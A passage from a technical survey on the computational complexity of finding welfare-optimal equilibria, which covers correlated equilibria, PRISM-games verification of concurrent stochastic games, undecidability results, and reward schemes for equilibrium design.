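Approximating the best equilibrium sum is also hard. With n = 4 and ε = 0.001, the best sum is 6 if the formula is satisfiable and 0.002 if it is not. An algorithm that guaranteed even a thousandth of the best sum would report at least 0.006 in the first case and at most 0.002 in the second, so it would decide satisfiability. Since ε can be as small as we like, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best sum unless P = NP. The same is true of the best minimum.

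Such ratios depend on where zero lies on the payoff scale, so Conitzer and Sandholm use only games whose lowest payoff is 0. Their construction meets this condition when n is at least 4. Gilboa and Zemel's construction contains large negative payoffs. If we shift all its payoffs so that the lowest is 0, the good and bad equilibria have nearly equal payoffs, so the construction does not rule out good approximations.

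A designer might instead relax the equilibrium condition by assuming that agents ignore small gains. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that an approximate equilibrium needs only about log m of an agent's m actions. Trying all such combinations takes roughly m to the power log m steps, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. This version is therefore unlikely to be NP-hard, but *How hard is it to approximate the best nash equilibrium?* gives evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm finds approximate equilibria with high welfare.

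### Three or more agents

With three agents, the threshold problem is complete for ∃R (the existential theory of the reals), the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. ∃R contains NP and lies within PSPACE. Guessing which actions the agents use is no longer enough, because each agent's expected payoff involves products of the other agents' probabilities.

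Vittorio Bilò and Marios Mavronicolas first proved this result, and Berthelsen and Hansen (2020), in *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria*, give a shorter proof that turns equations into a game. Take these two equations, where x₁ + x₂ = 1 and y₁ + y₂ = 1:

1. x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ = 0
2. x₁y₁ − x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ − x₂y₂ = 0

The first equation simplifies to x₁ = y₁ and the second to 2x₁y₁ = 1. Agent 1 chooses an equation and a sign, plus or minus. Agent 2 chooses i and agent 3 chooses j, each either 1 or 2, with probabilities xᵢ and yⱼ. Agent 1's payoff is the coefficient of xᵢyⱼ in the chosen equation, multiplied by the chosen sign. Agents 2 and 3 each lose that amount, so the sum of all payoffs is minus agent 1's payoff.

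Agent 1 can secure 0 by picking the sign at random, so no equilibrium has a sum above 0. If the left side of either equation differs from 0, agent 1 can name that equation with the right sign and get more than 0. An equilibrium with a sum of at least 0 therefore exists exactly when the equations have a solution. Here, agents 2 and 3 must choose 1 with probability 1/√2 (about 0.707), which is irrational even though every payoff in the table is −1, 0 or 1.

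The at-most-k version of the problem is also ∃R-complete. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), most such results hold even if every payoff is 0 or 1, as it is for agents that either meet or miss their goals.

### Correlated equilibrium

The best equilibrium becomes easy to find if the agents need not randomise independently. Robert Aumann proposed in 1974 that a trusted mediator could draw a joint action from a known distribution and privately tell each agent only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by disobeying, whatever the mediator tells it, as long as the others obey. Let x(s) be the probability of the joint action s. For every agent i and every pair of its actions a and b, the condition is

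Σ x(a, s₋ᵢ) · (uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ)) ≥ 0,

where uᵢ is agent i's payoff and the sum runs over the other agents' joint actions s₋ᵢ.

These conditions and the expected sum of payoffs are linear in the probabilities. A linear program with one variable per table entry therefore finds the correlated equilibrium with the highest expected sum in polynomial time, for any number of agents. A similar program finds the highest minimum expected payoff, as for the planner in mean-payoff games. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the agents' actions are independent. In that case x(s) is a product of the agents' separate probabilities, which a linear program cannot express.

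The game of chicken shows what a mediator can add. Two drivers approach a junction, and each can stop or go.

| | Second driver stops | Second driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver stops** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **First driver goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria in deterministic strategies. In each, one driver goes and the other stops, and their payoffs sum to 9. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver stops with probability ⅔. The expected payoff is then 6 · ⅔ + 2 · ⅓ = 4⅔ for stopping and 7 · ⅔ = 4⅔ for going, so the two drivers' expected payoffs sum to 9⅓.

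For the correlated equilibria, let a be the probability that both drivers stop, b that only the second goes, c that only the first goes, and d that both go. When told to stop, the first driver obeys if a ≤ 2b and the second if a ≤ 2c. When told to go, the first obeys if c ≥ 2d and the second if b ≥ 2d. The first two conditions give a ≤ b + c, so a is at most ½. The sum of payoffs is 12a + 9b + 9c = 9(a + b + c) + 3a, so it is at most 9 + 1.5 = 10.5. The drivers reach 10.5 if a = ½, b = c = ¼ and d = 0.

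| Outcome | a | b | c | d | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first driver goes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 9⅓ | 4⅔ |
| Traffic light | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 9 | 4½ |
| Best correlated equilibrium | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | 0 | 10.5 | 5¼ |
| Worst correlated equilibrium | 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Planner's optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 |

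The best correlated equilibrium is the mixed equilibrium with the collisions removed and the other probabilities scaled up. Its welfare is still below the planner's 12 because a driver who knows that the other will stop will choose to go.

Correlation can also lower welfare below that of any Nash equilibrium. The worst correlated equilibrium has a total payoff of only 7.2, so a designer has to control which distribution the mediator uses. Agents that learn from repeated play can approach correlated equilibria without a mediator, but Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (2008), knew of no way to steer such learning towards the best one.

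Mediators can also advise agents in systems that run over time. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, however, a mediator cannot help, because an agent told to cooperate always gains by defecting.

### Games too large for a table

A payoff table for 50 agents with two actions each covers 2⁵⁰ joint actions, about 10¹⁵, so reading it or solving a linear program of that size is infeasible. Real systems often have a shorter description. In a graphical game, each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours. With three neighbours each, 16 numbers per agent are enough, or 800 in all. In a polymatrix game, each agent plays a two-player game with every other agent, using the same action in all of them, and its payoff is the sum of the payoffs from these games. In a congestion game, the agents choose resources such as roads, and the delay on each resource depends on how many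 agents use it.

For these and several other kinds of compactly described games, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds some correlated equilibrium. The linear program has exponentially many variables but few constraints, so the algorithm works on the dual, which has few variables but exponentially many constraints. It builds the equilibrium as a mixture of polynomially many distributions, in each of which the agents act independently. The original algorithm could fail to produce an exact equilibrium. Jiang and Leyton-Brown fix this in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*.

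Finding a correlated equilibrium with the highest sum is NP-hard in eight of these classes, including graphical, polymatrix and congestion games. For graphical games, the proof again starts from a formula, now with three variables per clause. Each variable has an agent that chooses true or false and always gets 0. Each clause has an agent that points to one of the clause's variables and gets 1 if that variable's value satisfies the clause. The highest possible sum equals the largest number of clauses that a single assignment can satisfy.

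The variables' agents are indifferent and the clauses' agents want what the planner wants, so the planner's optimum is always an equilibrium. The difficulty therefore does not come from self-interest, just as in the reachability games built from formulas. The problem looks easy when the game is given as a payoff table, because the table's length already grows with the number of possible assignments, and an algorithm that tries them all counts as fast relative to that length.

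The best correlated equilibrium can still be found in polynomial time for some compact games. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden show this for anonymous games, where an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others choose each action. They also show it for graphical games whose network resembles a tree, where an algorithm can solve small overlapping parts and combine the results.

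All these games give each agent a manageable list of actions. If an agent instead chooses a point from a region defined by linear inequalities, the region may have exponentially many corners. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium is then PPAD-complete, so correlated equilibria are no longer easier to find than Nash equilibria.

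### Trading welfare against the incentive to deviate

Agents may tolerate a small loss, for example because changing strategy takes effort. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) study how much welfare this tolerance allows in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*. They use coarse correlated equilibria, in which each agent decides whether to follow a mediator's recommendation before hearing it. For each tolerance ε, they seek the highest expected sum of payoffs among distributions from which no agent can gain more than ε by switching to a fixed action.

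This version of the Prisoner's Dilemma is the familiar one with every payoff divided by 5. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.1 raises the best sum of payoffs from 0.4 to 1.0. In the original units, a tolerance of ½ raises the sum from 2 to 5. The mediator tosses a coin to decide which agent cooperates while the other defects. An agent that always defected would gain 1 in half of the cases, or ½ on average, which equals the tolerance.

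The best sum is 2 + 6ε for ε up to ½, and 5 + (2ε − 1)/3 from there to ε = 2, where both agents always cooperate. The first half unit of tolerance adds 3 to the sum, but the next one and a half units add only 1. This is because each agent can gain 2 by deviating from mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation uses up much more of the tolerance than having one agent cooperate.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in any game, this curve never falls and its slope never increases. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a tolerance of ε is therefore enough to achieve at least a fraction ε of the planner's optimum. The mediator can use the optimum with probability ε and an exact equilibrium otherwise. An agent can gain at most 1 by deviating in the first case and nothing in the second, so its expected gain is at most ε.

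When a game is given as a payoff table, a linear program can compute any point on the curve. For compact games, the paper's algorithm runs in time exponential only in how far the pattern of interactions is from a tree. In the eight hard classes of Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, even finding the curve's starting point, at ε = 0, is NP-hard.

### Payments between agents

Agents can also remove the incentive to deviate by paying one another. In Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, each agent promises payments to others before play, and a recipient is paid only if it follows an agreed strategy. Like the side payments in negotiated deals, these transfers add up to zero and require payoffs in a common currency.

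Suppose the agents in the original Prisoner's Dilemma agree that the first defects and the second cooperates, for payoffs of (5, 0). The second agent could gain 1 by defecting, which would reduce the first agent's payoff by 4. The first agent is therefore willing to transfer 1 to the second to keep it cooperating, and the payoffs become (4, 1).

Payments can also support mutual cooperation. Each agent promises to pay 2 to the other if the other cooperates. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 3. If one agent defects, it gets 5 but still owes 2 and receives no payment, so it also ends up with 3 and gains nothing. Withdrawing the promise does not help either, because the other agent would then defect, leaving the one that withdrew with only the 2 it receives for cooperating.

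These checks change one decision at a time, as the paper's definition does. In some games, an agent could gain by changing its promises and its action together, and the planner's optimum may then not be a full equilibrium of the game with payments. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem with a mediator who makes binding offers covering both payments and actions. Each agent must accept or decline its offer as a whole. In any finite game, such offers can support every choice of strategies whose total payoff is at least that of the worst Nash equilibrium.

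For polymatrix games, the paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds strategies and payments without a mediator. It looks for a stationary point of the expected sum, where no small change in the agents' probabilities gives a first-order improvement. Such a point may be far from the optimum. Suppose two agents each get 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. If both toss a fair coin, the expected sum is 1 and the point is stationary, although the planner could reach 2. Finding the highest sum in a polymatrix game is NP-hard in general, and payments do not make it easier.

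## Welfare-optimal equilibria in probabilistic systems

Robots and network protocols act repeatedly in environments where messages get lost and motors slip. The usual model for such systems is the concurrent stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In this model, a state and a joint action determine a probability distribution over next states. The agents may also randomise, so their strategies produce a distribution over runs. Each agent maximises an expected value, such as the probability of reaching a target or its total reward over a fixed number of steps.

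For example, suppose two programs share a server. At every step, each program runs either gently or hard. If either runs hard, the server breaks with probability ¾ after that step and stays broken, and both programs then get 0 forever. While the server works, they get these rewards per step:

| | Second runs gently | Second runs hard |
|---|---|---|
| **First runs gently** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First runs hard** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

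Over two steps, this game has equilibria with expected totals of 10, 8.2 and 5. A tool that reports the programs' expected total therefore needs a rule for choosing an equilibrium.

### Asking for the best equilibrium

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, choose the equilibrium with the highest sum of payoffs. They implemented this rule in version 3.0 of PRISM-games, a model checker for probabilistic games. Earlier versions handled only turn-based games between coalitions with directly opposed aims.

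The user writes a query in an extension of temporal logic. For the server, the query is

⟨⟨p₁ : p₂⟩⟩ max=? (R[C≤2] + R[C≤2]),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two programs and R[C≤2] is the expected reward accumulated over two steps. Replacing "=?" with "≥ 9" turns the query into a welfare threshold with a yes or no answer. The "max" ranges only over equilibria, so the result can be lower than the planner's optimum. When the numbers are costs, such as energy or waiting time, the user writes "min". The agents then minimise their own costs, and the tool looks for the equilibrium with the lowest total.

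### One iteration on the server

The algorithm works backwards from the last step. With one step left and a working server, running hard gives a program a higher payoff whatever the other program does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0). The only equilibrium therefore gives (2, 2), which the algorithm stores as the value of the working state. The value of the broken state is (0, 0).

With two steps left, the algorithm builds a new one-shot game for the working state. Each entry is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. If both programs run gently, the server survives and each gets 3 + 2 = 5. If either runs hard, the server survives with probability ¼, so the expected value of the next state is ¼ · 2 = ½ for each.

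| | Second runs gently | Second runs hard |
|---|---|---|
| **First runs gently** | 5, 5 | ½, 4½ |
| **First runs hard** | 4½, ½ | 2½, 2½ |

Both programs running gently is now an equilibrium, because a program that ran hard instead would gain 1 now but lose 1½ on average later. Both running hard is still an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each runs gently with probability ⅘ and gets 4.1. The algorithm keeps the first equilibrium, stores (5, 5) and moves on to the game with three steps left, where the same calculation gives (8, 8).

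Most of the computation goes into solving these one-shot games. PRISM-games encodes the equilibrium conditions for an SMT solver, a program that searches for solutions to formulas combining logic and arithmetic. The solver lists all the equilibria, and PRISM-games picks the one with the highest sum. In one family of random games, solving a game took 0.3 seconds with 8 actions per agent and 765 seconds with 16. A game from another family, with 12 actions per agent, had more than half a million equilibria and took 6,368 seconds.

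The tool avoids solving some of these games by treating the two agents as a single decision-maker once the value of one agent's objective can no longer change. Both agents then maximise the remaining objective, which is a simpler problem. This is consistent with equilibrium because the agent whose value is fixed is indifferent between its choices. But it also has no reason to help the other agent, so the reported welfare depends on it choosing to do so.

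### What the tool guarantees

The resulting strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so no agent threatens to act against its own interest. The equilibrium is exact for objectives with a fixed number of steps. For objectives without a deadline, such as eventually reaching a target, the tool uses value iteration, which repeats a calculation until the values hardly change. Kwiatkowska and colleagues assume that each agent's objective is settled with probability 1 whatever the agents do, since otherwise the values can oscillate forever. They then prove that for every ε > 0, enough iterations lead to strategies where no agent, in any state, can gain more than ε by changing its own strategy.

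The tool cannot detect when it has done enough iterations. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching its target at each step, so the probability that it eventually does is 1. A tool that stops when the relative change in the computed probability falls below one in a million would stop at about 0.5.

Choosing the best equilibrium in every state also does not always give the best equilibrium of the whole game. Suppose agent 1 can stop, which gives payoffs (2, 10), or continue to a state where each agent chooses left or right. There they get 3 each if both choose left, 1 each if both choose right, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm stores (3, 3) for that state, so agent 1 continues and the payoffs sum to 6. If the agents planned to choose right instead, agent 1 would stop and the payoffs would sum to 12. These strategies are subgame perfect too, because neither agent gains by choosing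 left alone.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues state in their theorem that the computed strategies are also welfare-optimal. In the proof, they argue that the algorithm picks the best equilibrium of each one-shot game. As the example shows, this makes the strategies optimal only given the values already fixed for later states.

Ties can cause the same problem. When several equilibria have the highest sum, PRISM-games selects the one that is best for the first agent. Suppose agent 1 can stop, which gives the two agents (2, 5), or continue, which leads to two equilibria with values (3, 1) and (1, 3). The tool selects (3, 1), so agent 1 continues and the sum is 4. If the user had numbered the agents the other way round, the tool would have selected the equilibrium that is better for the other agent. The agent who moves first would then have stopped, and the sum would have been 7.

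Littman, Ravi and colleagues (2012), in *An Efficient Optimal-Equilibrium Algorithm for Two-player Game Trees*, pointed out that bottom-up solving can miss the best equilibrium even when the two agents take turns and see everything. The highest welfare in such games sometimes requires an agent to randomise, and their algorithm finds the best equilibrium in polynomial time. For agents that act simultaneously, *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) gives an algorithm that starts from the bottom-up solution and improves it in rounds. Each round selects one history, keeps the strategies fixed everywhere else, and looks for the best equilibrium under this restriction. Welfare never falls from one round to the next. In the example, a round that selected the history in which agent 1 continues would reconsider both states together and find the sum of 12.

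### More than two coalitions

The original method divides the agents into two coalitions, and the members of each coalition share an objective. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) allows any number of coalitions, which is needed for applications such as secret sharing among three parties.

The one-shot games become much harder to solve with three or more coalitions. The tool solves a nonlinear optimisation problem for each possible set of actions in use. The shortcut for finished agents, in which a finished coalition helps the other one, works only with two coalitions. With three, handing the finished coalition's actions to one of the remaining coalitions would give that coalition an unfair advantage over the other.

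### Shared signals and fairness

*Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) avoids the nonlinear problems by letting agents coordinate through a shared random signal. The tool then finds a correlated equilibrium in each state by solving one linear program. For a random game with three agents and four actions each, this reduced the time from 598.5 seconds to 0.08 seconds. With eight agents and three actions each, the linear program took 22.8 seconds, while the search for a Nash equilibrium exceeded its 30-minute limit.

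The same paper adds a second way to select an equilibrium, called social fairness, which minimises the difference between the highest and lowest expected payoffs. Its example has three cars at a junction, where the second car's path crosses those of the other two. A car gets 5 for proceeding safely and −5 for yielding, but all get −10 if everyone yields. A car that collides gets −100 or −1,000, depending on who had right of way.

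| Equilibrium | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum, with or without a signal | 5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fairest without a signal | −9.25 | −9.93 | −9.32 | −28.5 |
| Fairest with a signal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a signal, a coin toss decides whether the second car or the other two go first. Without one, the cars yield almost all the time in the fairest equilibrium, and every car is worse off than in the equilibrium with the highest sum, even the car that yields in the latter. Maximising social fairness can therefore select an outcome that is worse for every agent than another equilibrium. Maximising the egalitarian minimum would never do so, since it ranks outcomes by the worst-off car's payoff, and −5 is better than −9.93.

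The fairness criterion can also leave welfare undetermined. In the game of chicken, the best and the worst correlated equilibria both give the two drivers equal payoffs, so a designer needs a further rule to choose between them.

Finding a fair correlated equilibrium took longer in the experiments because of how Kwiatkowska and colleagues encoded fairness, not because of fairness itself. They define the highest and lowest payoffs with "if … then" constraints, which their fast linear solver did not accept, so they used a slower SMT solver. A linear program can avoid these constraints by minimising M − m, where M is at least every agent's expected payoff and m is at most every agent's. At the optimum, M and m equal the highest and lowest payoffs.

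### Case studies

The smallest case study in the first paper shows how much cooperation can help. Two users share a radio channel, and each has enough energy for one transmission. If both transmit in the same time slot, each succeeds with probability q. With q = ½ and two slots, a user who treats the other as an opponent does best to pick a slot at random, which guarantees success with probability ¾. If both do this, they collide half the time and their success probabilities add up to 1.5. In the welfare-optimal equilibrium, they use different slots and the sum is 2. If each user instead wants to be among the first to transmit successfully, both transmit at once in the only welfare-optimal equilibrium, and the sum is 1.

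A larger study models Aloha, a protocol for sharing a channel. Each user has one packet and wants to minimise the expected time until it gets through. When k users transmit at once, each packet succeeds with probability 0.8/k. After a failure, a user waits a random number of slots, drawn from a range that doubles with each further failure up to a limit. In the equilibrium with the lowest total time, one user sends first and the others follow in turn. A user whose packet fails lets all the others try before it sends again. No user gains by sending out of turn, because a collision would probably mean a longer wait.

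This order favours whoever goes first. Under the fair correlated equilibrium, a shared signal picks the next sender, at first with equal probability and later favouring users who have had fewer opportunities to send. All users have the same expected time, and the total is within 2% of the lowest equilibrium total. Without a signal, two users who want equal times have to randomise independently, so they sometimes collide and take longer.

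In the power-control study, each phone in a network can raise its signal strength, which improves its own transmission but drains its battery and interferes with the others. Each attempt fails with probability 0.2. Under the welfare-optimal strategies for two phones, both wait until their batteries are almost empty. One phone then tries to raise its power, and if it succeeds, the other does so in the next step, when the first phone's battery is empty and interference no longer affects it. With three phones, a shared signal raises the rewards because the phones can use it to settle which one goes next after a failed attempt, instead of each having to decide at random.

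The table gives solving times in seconds from the 2022 experiments, which had a two-hour limit. The last two systems are a game in which players invest in a common fund and a market in which investors decide when to cash in their shares. A dash means the paper's table gives no time.

| System | Agents | States | Best Nash | Best correlated | Fair correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha | 2 | 2,778 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 23.3 |
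| Aloha | 3 | 107,799 | – | 80.1 | 114.6 |
| Aloha | 4 | 68,689 | 1,042.9 | 58.8 | – |
| Aloha | 5 | 1,797,742 | – | 4,936.8 | over 7,200 |
| Power control | 2 | 32,812 | 564.5 | 177.9 | – |
| Power control | 3 | 42,156 | – | 147.0 | over 7,200 |
| Common fund | 3 | 16,202 | 27.5 | 1.9 | – |
| Investors | 2 | 71,731 | – | 47.5 | 2,401.9 |

The number of states is a poor predictor of running time, which also depends on the number of actions in each state and the number of iterations. Power control with two phones has less than half as many states as Aloha with four users, but finding its best correlated equilibrium took three times as long. *Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties* (Santos, 2020) describes ten applications of the tool, including robot coordination and intrusion detection.

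### When the probabilities are uncertain

All these results assume that the modeller knows the exact transition probabilities, and a small error can change which equilibria exist. In the two-step server game, running gently is an equilibrium only if hard use breaks the server with probability at least ½. If the true probability is 0.4, a program that runs hard against a gentle one gets 4 + 0.6 · 2 = 5.2, which is more than the 5 it would get by running gently. Then the only equilibrium is for both to run hard, and the sum drops from 10 to 6.4.

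He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, let the modeller give an interval for each probability instead of an exact value. Their extension of PRISM-games computes welfare-optimal equilibria under worst-case assumptions about the true values. PRISM-games is still under development. Version 3.2.2, listed on PRISM's news page in January 2026, supports a new binary file format for probabilistic models.

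### What no algorithm can decide

PRISM-games computes one particular equilibrium, so even if its reported sum is below a threshold, another equilibrium may reach it. No algorithm can determine for every game whether such an equilibrium exists. Ummels and Wojtczak proved that it is undecidable whether a stochastic game has an equilibrium in which each agent's expected payoff lies within given limits. They did this by translating the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, into a game. Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026), in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games*, note that the proof already works with 10 agents and in games that end with probability 1 whatever the agents do.

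We can extend the result to welfare thresholds. Suppose each agent i's payoff must lie between xᵢ and yᵢ. Before the game starts, we let agent i leave with xᵢ. We also add an agent whose payoff is the negative of agent i's and who can leave with −yᵢ. If anyone leaves, the game ends. Everyone is willing to stay only if all the payoffs are within their limits. A final agent, which never moves, receives whatever brings the total to 1 if everyone stays and to 0 if someone leaves. The new game has an equilibrium with an expected total payoff of at least 1 exactly when the original has an equilibrium within the limits. If the original game has 10 agents, the new one has 21.

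According to Henzinger and Thejaswini, the original problem stays undecidable if only the agents randomise or if only the transitions are random. It becomes decidable in polynomial space if neither is random, or if agents may randomise but have no memory. However, agents without memory cannot punish an earlier deviation unless the current state records it.

Henzinger and Thejaswini's own algorithm allows a margin of error ε instead. It must answer yes if some equilibrium meets the limits, and no if every set of strategies from which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating misses the limits by more than ε. In between, either answer is acceptable. Because the game ends with probability 1, what the agents do after many steps hardly affects their expected payoffs. The algorithm therefore considers strategies that use the full history for a limited number of steps and then depend only on the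 current state. For each such set of strategies, it needs only each agent's expected payoff and the most that agent could get by deviating. The algorithm works backwards and covers the possible lists of these numbers with small cubes.

The algorithm's running time is exponential because a game may take very long to end. Let N be the number of states in which play continues and p the smallest positive transition probability. The chance that play lasts more than kN steps is at most (1 − pᴺ)ᵏ. If p = ½, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.01, the algorithm must consider k = 51 blocks of 3 steps when N = 3, but about 7 million blocks of 20 steps when N = 20. The problem is also PSPACE-hard, even when agents take turns.

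Checking whether given strategies form an equilibrium is easier than finding strategies that do. In *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026) show that this check is in PSPACE for subgame-perfect equilibria but EXPTIME-complete for Nash equilibria. This is surprising because subgame perfection is the stricter condition. A likely reason is that in a finite game, a checker can test subgame perfection by looking at single-step deviations, one history at a time. For Nash equilibrium, some of those deviations don't matter, and the checker has to work out a player's best deviation over the whole game.

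### Extreme attitudes to risk

Changing what the agents maximise can also restore decidability. *Finding equilibria* (Brice, 2025) considers agents with extreme attitudes to risk. An extreme pessimist values a choice of strategies by the worst payoff that has positive probability, and an extreme optimist by the best. A lottery that pays 100 with probability 0.999 and 0 otherwise is worth 0 to the pessimist and 100 to the optimist. Deciding whether some equilibrium keeps these perceived payoffs within given limits is NP-complete, but takes only polynomial time if all agents are optimists.

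Extreme attitudes to risk make the problem easier because they depend only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely those outcomes are. The problem is undecidable for more moderate attitudes, which Brice studies on a scale from pessimism to optimism that takes the probabilities into account. Brice's results are for games in which agents take turns, but Henzinger and Thejaswini prove that the problem with extreme attitudes remains NP-complete when agents act simultaneously, provided the game ends with probability 1.

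Extreme attitudes fit poorly with utilitarian welfare, though they may suit a safety-critical system in which one disaster is unacceptable. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two agents receives a prize worth 1. Their perceived payoffs add up to 2 if both are optimists, who each value the coin flip at 1, and to 0 if both are pessimists, who each value it at 0. Their actual payoffs always add up to 1.

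## Changing rewards so that equilibria have higher welfare

If verification shows that a system's equilibria are bad for the group, the designer can try to change the game. In classical mechanism design, the designer writes the rules from scratch. That is rarely possible for an existing system, such as a fleet of robots with different owners, but an outside party may still be able to pay the agents for certain behaviour. Gutierrez and colleagues call this approach equilibrium design.

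### Reward schemes and the two robots

The outside party, called the principal, has a specification φ and a budget β. It chooses a reward scheme κ, which gives every agent i a whole number κᵢ(s) ≥ 0 in every state s. The agent's weight in s rises from wᵢ(s) to wᵢ(s) + κᵢ(s), and the rest of the game stays the same. The scheme must satisfy

cost(κ) = Σᵢ Σₛ κᵢ(s) ≤ β.

The cost counts each reward once, even if the run returns to the rewarded state infinitely often, so it measures what the principal commits to rather than what it pays out over time. An earlier version of the work, *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (2021), calls these subsidy schemes.

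The example of the two delivery robots, which average ½ in equilibrium with or without collisions, shows how such a scheme works. The first robot shuttles between squares (0,0) and (2,1), and the second between (2,0) and (0,1). Every shortest route passes through one of the middle squares, (1,0) or (1,1).

Suppose the principal adds 1 to the first robot's reward whenever it reaches a corner from (1,0), and 1 to the second robot's reward whenever it reaches a corner from (1,1).

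| Middle square | First robot's payoffs | Average | Second robot's payoffs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | −1, 3 | 1 | −1, 2 | ½ |
| (1,1) | −1, 2 | ½ | −1, 3 | 1 |

Each robot can now guarantee itself a payoff of 1 whatever the other does, and no route gives a higher payoff. So in every equilibrium, the first robot eventually uses only (1,0) and the second only (1,1), which means they meet finitely many times.

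Each robot's reward must not depend on the other robot's position. Suppose the principal paid the second robot only when the two were in different middle squares. Both could then use (1,0) forever, with the first robot threatening to follow the second if it moved to (1,1). The second robot would gain nothing by moving, so the collisions would remain in equilibrium. The principal must therefore fund each reward for every position of the other robot. Paying the robots in the middle squares has the same effect, and if we also keep only the shortest routes, the game has ten joint states. Each robot is in its assigned square in four of them, so the scheme costs 8.

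### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

Gutierrez and colleagues distinguish two tasks:

- Weak implementation asks for a scheme within the budget under which some equilibrium satisfies φ.
- Strong implementation asks for a scheme within the budget under which at least one equilibrium exists and every equilibrium satisfies φ.

If φ says that the robots meet only finitely often, weak implementation costs nothing, because a collision-free equilibrium already exists. Strong implementation requires payments.

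For weak implementation, the algorithm guesses a scheme along with the bounds and punishments it guesses for E-Nash. It then searches the rewarded game for a suitable run. With m agent-state pairs, a budget of β allows (β + m choose m) schemes. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has eight such pairs, so a budget of 100 allows about 350 billion schemes. But each scheme is short to write down, so weak implementation is NP-complete for GR(1) specifications, as E-Nash is. For LTL specifications, it is PSPACE-complete.

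Strong implementation is also PSPACE-complete for LTL, but for GR(1) it is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. In the weak version, the algorithm can guess the scheme and the good equilibrium together. In the strong version, all equilibria under the scheme must satisfy φ. A single bad equilibrium rules out a scheme, so the algorithm has to guess a scheme and then solve a coNP problem to check it. The printed algorithm looks for bad equilibria only under the bounds it guessed for the good one. It should consider all bounds, but this correction does not change the complexity class.

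To prove that the strong version is this hard, Gutierrez and colleagues translate statements of the form "for some values of the x's, ψ holds for all values of the y's" into games. Their construction has a gap, because after the first agent picks a part of ψ, the second agent can choose y-values that make that part false, even if ψ is always true.

We can close the gap by adapting the tour of clauses that Ummels and Wojtczak use for bounds on payoffs. A guide tours the clauses of the negation of ψ and picks an alternative from each, and an endless tour violates the specification. As before, the y-agents have a reason to end the tour if the guide contradicts itself. Each x-variable has an agent that gets 1 at every step. This agent can leave by one exit when the guide picks X and by another when it picks "not X", but gains nothing by leaving because both exits also give it 1. If the principal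 adds 1 to the reward at the first exit, the agent leaves whenever the guide picks X, which amounts to setting X to false. Adding 1 at the second exit sets X to true.

The budget is one unit per x-variable. To make the principal spend a unit on each, the construction gives every x-variable a branch that the guide can enter at the start and that only the variable's agent can leave, by the same two exits. If neither exit has a reward, staying there forever is another bad equilibrium. The guide's weights are too large for the budget to influence it, and an indifferent agent can cancel a tour before it begins, which deters the guide from abandoning a branch. A scheme that removes every bad equilibrium then exists exactly when the statement is true. Some equilibrium always exists because the agents take turns.

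### The cheapest scheme

The principal may also want to know the smallest sufficient budget. It can find this budget by binary search, solving one implementation problem per step. For GR(1), this takes polynomial time with an NP oracle in the weak version and a Σ₂ᵖ oracle in the strong version. For LTL, both versions can be solved in polynomial space. Gutierrez and colleagues prove matching lower bounds.

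The lower bound for the weak version with GR(1) comes from the travelling salesman problem. Suppose one agent moves between three cities whose pairwise distances are 3, 4 and 5, and the specification requires it to visit each city infinitely often. Each move gives a reward of 5 minus the distance, and the agent can leave at any time for a state that gives 5 at every step forever. A round trip gives 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, while three steps in that state give 15. The principal therefore has to add 12, which is the length of the trip. In general, the minimum the principal must add is the length of the shortest tour.

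To confirm that b is the smallest sufficient budget, the principal needs two queries, one to check that b is sufficient and one to check that b − 1 is not. A third query determines whether a second scheme has the same cost.

### Adding a welfare threshold

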